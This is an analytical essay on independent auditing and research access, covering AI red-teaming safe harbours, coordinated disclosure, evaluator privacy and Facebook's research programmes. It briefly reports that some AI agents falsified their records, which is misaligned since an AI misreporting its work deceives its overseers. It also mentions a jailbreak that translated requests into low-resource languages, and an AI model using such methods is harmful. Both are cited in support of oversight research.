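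Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors rotate after a set period, as listed companies in Britain must do with their auditors. Rotation limits how close assessors can get to the company, but it also loses knowledge. METR's team learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that some agents had falsified their records, and a new team each year would have to start over. A compromise in American accounting rules might suit AI better. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. Illinois already requires the lead auditor to sign each report and the report to name everyone who worked on it, so the state could easily check whether auditors were following a similar rule.

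## Research without an invitation, and the access programmes offered to researchers

An auditor working under the Illinois law still depends on the developer for documents and payment. People who test a product already on sale don't need the company's cooperation, because they can sign up as customers, run their tests and publish the results. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested face-analysis software from three companies this way in *Gender Shades*.

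### Gender Shades

Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, made software that, among other things, guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. None of the companies reported in their documentation how accurate it was on existing tests. Those tests might not have revealed much anyway, because they included few people with dark skin. In the two photo collections that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin.

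They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They labelled everyone male or female because the software used only those two labels. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through all three products, which got the following percentages of each group wrong.

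| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products were right 88% to 94% of the time across the whole collection, which a company could have advertised as a decent result, but two of them misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

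The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so bad photographs might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were good and consistent for both lighter- and darker-skinned members of parliament. The pattern held, and Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women but made no other errors.

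In Gender Shades, the researchers chose the products, designed the test and named the companies. They had only black-box access, so they could show that the software failed but not why. They also weren't complete outsiders, because Gebru was at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, and a sceptic might note that Microsoft did best of the three. But the paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the test, and IBM later ran its own version.

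### What the follow-up can prove

In December 2017, two months before the results became public, the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with all company names removed. By the following August, each company had released a new version of its software. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the new versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The rate was down to about 1.5% for Microsoft but was still about 17% for IBM.

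They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a small face-recognition company, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The comparison is too small to prove that naming a company makes it fix its product. If naming had no effect and the ranking of the five companies were random, the three named ones would still take the top three places one time in ten. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick these two at random. They chose Amazon after it came out that the company was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit.

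The companies' own announcements are better evidence, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. IBM's update came only 66 days after it received the paper, so it may already have been working on one. But the follow-up shows that a large improvement was possible within months, which made it hard for a company to blame its errors on the difficulty of photographing dark skin.

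The improvement was also limited to the problem that the audit measured, and related problems remained. In 2019 NIST studied 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

A test's result can depend on who scores it. Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM's software had an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women. IBM reported a rate of about 3.5% from its own version of the test, in which it counted only the answers that the software gave with at least 99% confidence.

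IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020. The systems that worry people today do far more than sort portraits into two groups, and they are harder to test without permission.

### When the test itself breaks the rules

Researchers can test a face-analysis service through normal use, by sending it portraits. Testing whether a chatbot will help make a weapon requires requests that fall outside normal use, and the terms of service usually let the company close the account of anyone who makes them, or even sue them.

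*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that these rules deter honest researchers as well as criminals. Losing an account is a serious penalty, because researchers often need the same account for the rest of their work. They also usually have no other way to study the system, because a chatbot's answers, unlike public social media posts, are visible only to the user and the company.

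"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, researchers doing public interest work had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved. The one case it describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to make it harder to open new accounts.

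In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause had no exception for research, so a threat that may be reasonable against someone selling pirated pictures could also apply to researchers. The obvious way for them to show that an image generator copies protected work is to make it do so.

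The legal risk is harder to assess. In the United States, a company could in theory sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that bans getting around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues give examples of legal threats against security researchers but none of an AI developer suing someone for safety research. Their closest example is OpenAI's claim, in response to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to collect evidence. A newspaper preparing a lawsuit is in a different position from a university lab, but a cautious university lawyer might still be concerned.

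It is also hard to say how much research never happened. The authors relied on informal conversations with colleagues, almost all of whom had gone ahead with their research, so the sample includes few people who gave up. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their bibliography lists dozens of published attacks on language models, including one that got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages with little training data.

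Three of the same researchers answered this objection in a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They said that much of the published work came from labs with direct connections to the companies they were testing, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers might not want to take the risk. That is plausible, but the memo doesn't measure it.

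The deterrent may have a bigger effect on which questions people study. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers might pick milder attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more shocking. Many chose Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. Their work helps research on Llama, but the public learns little from it about closed products with many more users.

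Even researchers who keep their accounts work with less information than invited testers. When a closed chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. The four organisations that OpenAI hired to attack GPT-6 Astra had an interface that showed which it was. A company can also change or retire a model during a study, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

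### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbour. The company would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research and, if someone else sued the researcher, say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith.

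In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users or disrupting the service, stop if they came across private data, and promptly report what they found. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The protection depends on researchers' conduct and doesn't require prior approval. In court, researchers would have to show that they had followed the rules. The authors argue that this gives criminals no new protection, because someone who used a model to commit fraud couldn't meet the conditions. They also insist that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either company could withdraw its promise just when researchers needed it.

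A company can give up its right to sue researchers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, especially sexual images of children, whatever the reason. The paper proposed that governments deal with that problem through new laws or official guidance.

The other promise is a technical safe harbour, under which the company wouldn't suspend accounts for good-faith research. This may matter more in practice, since such suspensions have happened. It is also harder to provide, because an automated filter has to classify activity at once, without the months a court has to work out what somebody was doing.

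An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 and signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates made the same two requests. As quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, so that people who follow the rules would be protected from "counterproductive account suspensions".

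Some developers already offered part of this. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024.

| Protection | Companies offering at least some of it |
|---|---|
| Special access for researchers, or a model they can download | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| A legal promise or a policy that permits some testing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |
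| Some explanation when the company blocks a request | Google, Inflection |
| An appeal against a suspension | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

No company appears in every row. The legal promises in the second row are weaker than they look, because most covered only traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account.

### Why access programmes are no substitute

A developer might reply that researchers can apply to test its models through its access programme. In early 2024, OpenAI's programme included subsidised credits, and Anthropic offered limited early access. OpenAI still has a programme for research on subjects such as safety and misuse, separate from its Red Teaming Network, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

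Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programmes but objected to relying on them, mainly because they were too small and poorly funded, they reached too narrow a group of people, and the companies chose who got in. A company can favour researchers who share its outlook without formally rejecting its critics. Applicants sometimes got no reply, and Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped.

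An impression of favouritism isn't proof of it, and the paper accepts that companies may have had too few people to read the applications. Either way, an applicant who gets no reply has to give up, wait, or do the work anyway and risk losing their account.

The objection about independence would still apply to a generous and well-run programme. Query credits don't by themselves stop the company from closing a researcher's account when the queries look dangerous. A researcher who needs more credits next year also has a reason to soften criticism of the company in this year's results. The company can also end the whole programme, as Twitter did with the research access it introduced in 2021.

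These problems should affect some kinds of research much more than others. An access programme probably works well for someone who wants to study how models reason and needs $1,000 worth of computing, but it works badly for someone who suspects that the company's main safety claim is false. The company has more to lose by approving the second project, even though that project could benefit the public more.

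Longpre and colleagues therefore treated the safe harbour as a precondition for better programmes. Under it, researchers could still apply for credits or early access, but they wouldn't need a company's approval to test a product it already sells to the public. The EU's Code of Practice provides part of this protection by forbidding signatories to retaliate against the evaluators they accept, but other researchers still depend on each company's terms.

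### What had changed by 2026

The campaign had some effect before the letter came out. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on the weaknesses of its models and to some academic work on safety. Anthropic opened its model safety bounty to outside applicants later in 2024.

These changes were modest. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere went further than the others, but that it was unclear exactly which activities those three companies protected. They wanted governments to require safe harbours if companies wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. The 2024 memo had already reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them.

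The most ambitious attempt at a common standard was the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced in January. HackerOne customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. They can then display a banner on their HackerOne page, so researchers know about these commitments before they start.

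This is close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, and it fills a gap in American policy. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example, might not count as security research.

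HackerOne's announcement says much less about the technical half and doesn't mention suspended accounts, appeals or independent review. The promises cover only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could welcome testing of its own product, but couldn't make promises on behalf of the model's developer. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers, but being a customer doesn't commit a company to the new safe harbour.

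The leading developers' own rules still cover outside research unevenly. The terms of Anthropic's security bounty exclude jailbreaks and harmful content, and they too reserve "final and sole discretion" over good faith. Someone who finds an easy way to make Claude write racist abuse can report it by email but doesn't qualify for that bounty or for the model safety bounty, which is limited to biology. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

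Promising not to punish people who find flaws costs a developer much less than paying for every flaw they find. A developer could therefore offer a broad safe harbour even if its bounty covers only a few kinds of flaw.

### Reporting a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw also need to know what to do with it. In software security, the finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company privately, giving it a fixed period to respond, and then publishing. The *Gender Shades* team did something similar when it sent its paper to the companies two months before publication.

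There are no settled rules yet for disclosing flaws in language models. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and whether to release the prompts they had used or only describe the results. Some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. This kept dangerous material from attackers, but also from other researchers who could have checked it and users who might have wanted to know about it.

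Whether to delay publication probably depends on the flaw. A finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili is of little use to an attacker, so there is no strong reason to delay it. For a working jailbreak for biological weapons, 90 days of secrecy seems worthwhile to allow time for a fix, and any other company whose models share the weakness also needs to be told. The 2024 memo suggested something like a helpline for AI flaws, which could pass a report on to everyone affected.

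Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) shows that a developer can accept outsiders publishing their findings. Researchers must notify the company before revealing a vulnerability, but under the terms quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports their right to "publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing. The policy covers the security of Anthropic's systems. An uninvited security researcher has more freedom to publish than a participant in the model safety bounty, who needs the company's consent to describe even a fixed jailbreak.

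### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Developers limit uninvited tests mainly because research can look exactly like misuse. A biologist testing a model's safeguards and a terrorist trying to get past them may type the same question. If developers exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim.

Even a very good reviewer would struggle to separate researchers from everyone else when researchers are a small share of the people asking. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask a model about dangerous pathogens, and 100 of them belong to researchers. A reviewer who clears 95% of the researchers and 1% of everyone else will clear 95 researchers and 99 other people. Most of those 99 are probably students or novelists, but the company can't be sure.

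To solve this, Longpre and colleagues proposed that researchers register in advance, giving their names, institution, account key, topic and timetable, along with any forbidden subjects they expected to raise. If the filters later flagged an account, company staff would look for a registration. They could suspend an unregistered account as usual. If the account was registered, they would check that the institution was on an agreed list, that the queries fitted the stated project, and that the researcher had followed the disclosure rules.

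A company that still had doubts could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

In my pathogen example, an impostor would now need a plausible project and a real institution willing to vouch for it, so the number of impostors who get through should be far below 99.

Another version would let trusted universities and nonprofits, rather than developers, approve researchers. Each institution would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse. The proposed starting point was the National AI Research Resource, an American government pilot through which companies already donate computing credits. Developers would have fewer applications to read, and critics of a company such as OpenAI wouldn't need its permission.

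Both versions share a weakness: they work best for people with institutions behind them. Southen, the only suspended researcher the paper identifies, is an artist, and a freelance journalist or a patient who notices bad medical advice would also lack that backing. A university that answers for its researchers' mistakes might turn down the riskiest projects, which may be the ones most worth doing. The paper also warns that companies could undermine the system by accepting only a few partners or excluding critical ones. Letting independent bodies vouch for people without an employer would help.

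Companies also worry about their trade secrets and the cost of reviewing applications. The 2024 memo adds that many of their legal teams are wary of making promises that the law doesn't require. The memo goes too far, though, in claiming that safety testing creates no additional risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Some will, but a published jailbreak also helps people who could never have found it themselves. The earlier paper is more careful, admitting that its authors need to engage more with counterarguments and that the trade-offs need more evidence.

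### Tests that evaluators need to keep secret

Researchers also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and the test will then measure memory as well as ability. A model that would otherwise score 40% will score 52% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52). A developer that trains on its users' conversations could pick up the questions by accident.

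*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict in set notation. Pₘ is the information that the developer, or model owner, wants to keep private, and Rₑ is the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅). For example, an evaluator may need details of the safeguards that the developer is afraid of leaking. There is also a privacy problem if the developer needs information that the evaluator wants to hide (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅). If both overlaps exist, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem.

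Most proposals for deeper access address only the developer's need for confidentiality. Bucknall and colleagues argue that neglecting the evaluator's need for it makes results less trustworthy. A developer that knows how an evaluator will score a model can train it to do well on that measure without making it any safer. Some test questions, such as those about cyberattacks or weapons, could also do harm if leaked, even if no developer trained on them.

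It is difficult to keep test questions secret from the developer of a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's computers and every question has to be sent there. ARC-AGI's organisers, who test reasoning with visual puzzles, faced this problem with OpenAI's o3. They ran the model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their most closely guarded set. This protected their best test, but they couldn't use it on one of the models people most wanted to measure.

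Evaluators need to know exactly which version of a model they are testing, but developers keep this secret. Otherwise, a company could submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more permissive one. The developer could easily resolve this conflict by giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design but let everyone check that the tested and released models are the same.

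Pre-registration makes the evaluator's problem somewhat worse. A researcher who lists sensitive topics and a timetable in advance tells the company what to prepare for, and a company that checks whether the queries fit the project has to read them. An independent reviewer could hold the registration and reveal it only if the company flagged the account. This would keep the plan secret until then, but the questions would still pass through the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and specialised hardware for ways to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Until such methods are practical, an evaluator who wants to reuse a test on a closed model has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

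## Facebook's approved research and the researchers it shut out

AI researchers who want a safe harbour often cite social media as the precedent to avoid. Longpre and colleagues argued that the platforms had used their terms of service to control who could study them, and worried that AI developers would follow. Facebook is a good test of that worry because it ran large programmes for approved researchers in the same years that it shut out a team that collected data without its permission. (The company renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

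### Social Science One

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Facebook later paid a $5 billion fine to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). During the scandal, professors Gary King and Nathaniel Persily persuaded Facebook to share data through a new body called Social Science One. Social Science One would choose the researchers without Facebook's involvement, and Facebook couldn't review their findings before publication, which were better terms than most AI evaluators get today.

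King and Persily had expected to have the data ready in two months, but it took twenty. After a year and a half, the project's leaders complained in a statement posted by the Social Science Research Council that scholars had received only a "light" version of little scientific value. The full dataset, released in February 2020, summarised how people had interacted with 38 million web links, each shared publicly more than 100 times.

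Privacy disputes caused much of the delay. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its consent decree, a settlement with the FTC, stopped it from letting researchers analyse data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook would bear the consequences if they were wrong. They eventually settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures and censors some of them to prevent anyone from being identified. This made most conclusions less certain and may have made some questions about small groups impossible to answer.

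The data also had a serious error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, noticed a problem in September 2021, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Facebook had left out about half of its American users, the ones whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that researchers had been publishing studies based on the data for about two years.

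In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how the missing users had affected their results. Fake news received 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the original data, and 7% once those users were restored. Both figures were far above the 2.5% in a separate, representative sample, so the study's main finding held. The gap arose because the dataset covered only widely shared links, and people share fake news more readily. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is poor evidence that the company was manipulating research. But approved researchers took a long time to catch a very large mistake, and only Facebook could correct the data.

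### The Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU), studied political advertising on Facebook without needing the company to hand over any data. Its researchers built a browser extension that thousands of volunteers installed. The extension copied the adverts each volunteer saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them. According to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), the project grew out of work that the news organisation ProPublica began in 2017, so the idea is older than Social Science One.

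*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gives Facebook's side. Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched their extension, that the extension would break the rules against scraping, or collecting data from a website automatically. In October it sent a formal letter giving them until 30 November, 45 days later and after the presidential election, to stop. Early in 2021 it invited them to use an approved dataset on how advertisers had targeted people during the election, but they declined. In early August it disabled their accounts and cut off the project's access to the platform.

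Clark objected that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected information about people who had never installed it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they took care not to collect names, user ID numbers or lists of friends, and that the volunteers had joined willingly. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* said that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose adverts were already public and stored in Facebook's own archive.

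That answers the complaint about this extension better than it answers Facebook's general worry. Cambridge Analytica's data had also come from someone who said he was doing research, and a company can't trust every tool that carries a university's name. But Facebook had been in contact with the NYU team for a year, long enough to examine one browser extension.

Clark also argued that the team didn't need to scrape, because the approved dataset was more comprehensive. In a letter to the company, published by the Office of Senator Warner, senators asked about press reports that the dataset covered only the three months before the election and left out adverts seen by fewer than 100 people. If those reports were right, a researcher couldn't have used it to study an advert running in August 2021, or one aimed at 60 voters in a single town. The volunteers' data was current and could include tiny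 campaigns. But the volunteers had selected themselves and saw only a small part of what Facebook showed other users, so a serious study of political advertising would have needed both datasets.

Facebook also cited its consent decree with the FTC as part of its privacy argument. Clark wrote that the company had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", which suggested that the decree had left it little choice. Two days after the closure became public, Levine (2021), then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, corrected this in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*. He told Mark Zuckerberg that the decree didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this. He also hoped the company wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

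Levine's letter established that closing the accounts was Facebook's own decision. He didn't conclude that the extension was safe or ask Facebook to restore the accounts, and he said settling individual disputes wasn't the FTC's role. In 2020, King and Persily had asked the FTC and the European Commission for explicit safe harbours for research on social media data. A safe harbour would have made it much harder for Facebook to blame the decree.

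### The 2020 election studies

While it was warning the NYU team, Facebook was working with outside academics on its most ambitious research project. They studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 election, partly through experiments. For example, some participants stopped using the platforms for a while, and others saw their feeds in reverse chronological order. The team planned 17 papers, and the first four came out in July 2023.

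Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project as an independent observer, sitting through more than 500 hours of meetings and reading the team's emails, drafts and governing documents. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Wagner called the studies trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and didn't want future collaborations to copy it.

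The academics had the final say on research design, methods and interpretation, and they took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the studies. But they never held the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let the academics invent new features to test whether these made people less polarised.

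Outsiders also had trouble knowing what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and understood that Meta had said no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that such data would have been possible. Another team on the project turned out to be using a different kind of network data. The episode may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. Wagner saw no such reticence in discussions of method, where Meta's staff were keen to help.

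Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they thought least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed, and there was an innocent reason for this order: experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Still, the first headlines suggested that Facebook hadn't done much harm to politics.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to that interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers. It held the statement back when the academics protested, but they couldn't stop it from giving the public its own interpretation of their work.

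### The end of CrowdTangle

Researchers and journalists who wanted to follow a rumour during an election could not wait almost three years for results, so they used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked public posts. When it closed, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney explained that it had let users search by keyword and download large datasets. They had used it to study far-right accounts during the pandemic and to check how well Meta was curbing vaccine misinformation.

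Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) reports that Meta disbanded CrowdTangle's support team and stopped admitting new users in 2021. Meta shut the tool down on 14 August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library instead, which it said would provide high-quality data and help the company meet new regulations. LAist reported that Meta considered the library more comprehensive, and Clegg called it "a very good-faith effort". Researchers must apply for access and belong to a university or nonprofit. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* reported that journalists, apart from fact-checkers, would get no direct access and would have to find a partner who had it.

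In May 2024, before CrowdTangle closed, a coalition of researchers surveyed 36 of its users. Thirty-two expected the closure to hinder their work, and some thought they might stop studying Facebook (Iyer, 2024, *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*). Only four of the 11 who had applied to the new library had gained access. People upset about the closure were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these problems were.

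*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) shows what one team lost. The team monitors Canadian politics online and had collected Facebook posts since early 2022, but its Facebook data stops on the day CrowdTangle closed. The library keeps data in a secure environment that didn't fit the team's system, and Facebook was too hard to scrape. The closure also pushed the team to write its own scraper for Instagram, a kind of data collection Meta dislikes.

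Researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) complained that the library let them download Facebook posts only from pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and profiles with at least 25,000 followers. These thresholds limit research most in small countries, where an influential politician may have fewer followers than a minor celebrity in the United States.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) provides the best measurement of what Instagram's and TikTok's official research tools leave out. The study recorded what the two platforms showed to fake accounts created for the research, then looked for the same posts through the official tools. The tools returned about half of the posts from Instagram's Explore feed and, for those posts, 42% of the types of accompanying data that Instagram sends to a user's browser. For TikTok's main feed, the figures were 75% and 17%. Both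 companies have changed their rules several times since, so the numbers may be out of date. The study could find these gaps only because it had collected data without relying on the official tools.

### A legal right to data in Europe

Before the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers depended on whatever the platforms chose to offer, according to the Irish media regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Article 40 of the Act gives them two legal routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes both. Since 2023, platforms have had to give eligible researchers access to data that anyone can see online. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to ask national regulators to approve them for non-public data. Under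 both routes, they must be independent of commercial interests, protect personal data, and study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections.

The first route has already led to a €120 million fine, which the European Commission imposed on X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. X had approved just under 5% of their requests, according to Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as an illegal delay. It also decided that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking the platform first, and that a platform can't ban this in its terms of service. Under the same rule in 2021, Facebook would have had a much weaker case for banning all scraping, though the NYU extension also collected some information that wasn't public.

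In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, speed up its vetting and change its terms. The Brussels Times reported in *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* that an EU advisory board thought the plan as a whole was insufficient. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) suggests that researchers test the plan by applying for access and comparing the results.

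The case against Meta has moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the companies' procedures were burdensome and often produced partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed, saying its tools met the law's requirements. TikTok said the Act conflicted with European privacy law, much as Facebook had told King and Persily years earlier (Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* quotes both). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding, but they cover how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. It is still investigating whether closing CrowdTangle left the public without a proper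 tool for monitoring elections in real time.

The route to non-public data has been harder for researchers to use. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the route opened. They wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because the company's European base is in Ireland, turned them down on five of seven points. The regulator found that they hadn't proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents weren't in one of its official languages.

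Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had published much guidance, and wrote something like a grant application when the regulator needed a legal case. They accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards, but think applicants now need their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Few freelance researchers or small nonprofits could manage that. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official told Brandstätter that no researcher had yet obtained any data (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

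In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) noted in September that the European Commission had since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because the Act has no category for AI. Researchers in Europe may therefore be able to demand data about ChatGPT that OpenAI's access programme doesn't offer.

### Did the approved research cause the refusal?

In Clark's post, Facebook explicitly cited the approved access it offered as a reason to refuse unapproved access. This is the clearest support in this history for the AI researchers' worry, but the reason Facebook gave publicly may not be why it made the decision.

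Facebook had other reasons to close the NYU accounts. It opposed scraping in general and had just paid an enormous fine over data that left its platform through a researcher. The same caution delayed Social Science One for more than a year, so it wasn't only an excuse for getting rid of critics. Facebook may also have considered what such research could do to its reputation and finances, as a commentator who had discussed the issue with its employees for years concluded in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*. Any of these motives could have led Facebook to close the accounts even without an approved programme.

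The timing doesn't settle whether the approved research made the difference at Facebook either. Facebook first objected to the extension months before it offered the team the election data, which suggests that the offer didn't prompt the objection. But Social Science One already existed by then and may have made managers more comfortable about saying no. X banned scraping while approving hardly any researchers, so a platform can shut people out without having a generous programme. Showing that the approved research mattered at Facebook would require evidence that its managers would have tolerated the extension if they had had nothing else to offer.

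## Does one form of participation displace another?

Research that Facebook approved may have made it easier for the company to refuse access to other researchers, and AI developers' programmes for outsiders could have the same effect. Whether they do depends partly on who controlled what in each case.

| Case | Who started it | Who chose evaluators and scope | Access | Who paid | Who controlled publication | What followed |
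|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's invited red-teaming | OpenAI | OpenAI, with suggestions from the experts | Early versions, some without safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI | Fixes before release |
| Bounties and contests | Mostly developers | Developers set the scope; people applied or entered | Mostly black-box | Mostly developers | Developers, except in open contests | Stronger safeguards at Anthropic |
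| Testing before release | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Evaluator chose methods; developer set time and access | Unreleased models, often for days | Donors or taxpayers, plus free use of models | Often the developer, through review or approval | Some repairs, but no power to delay release |
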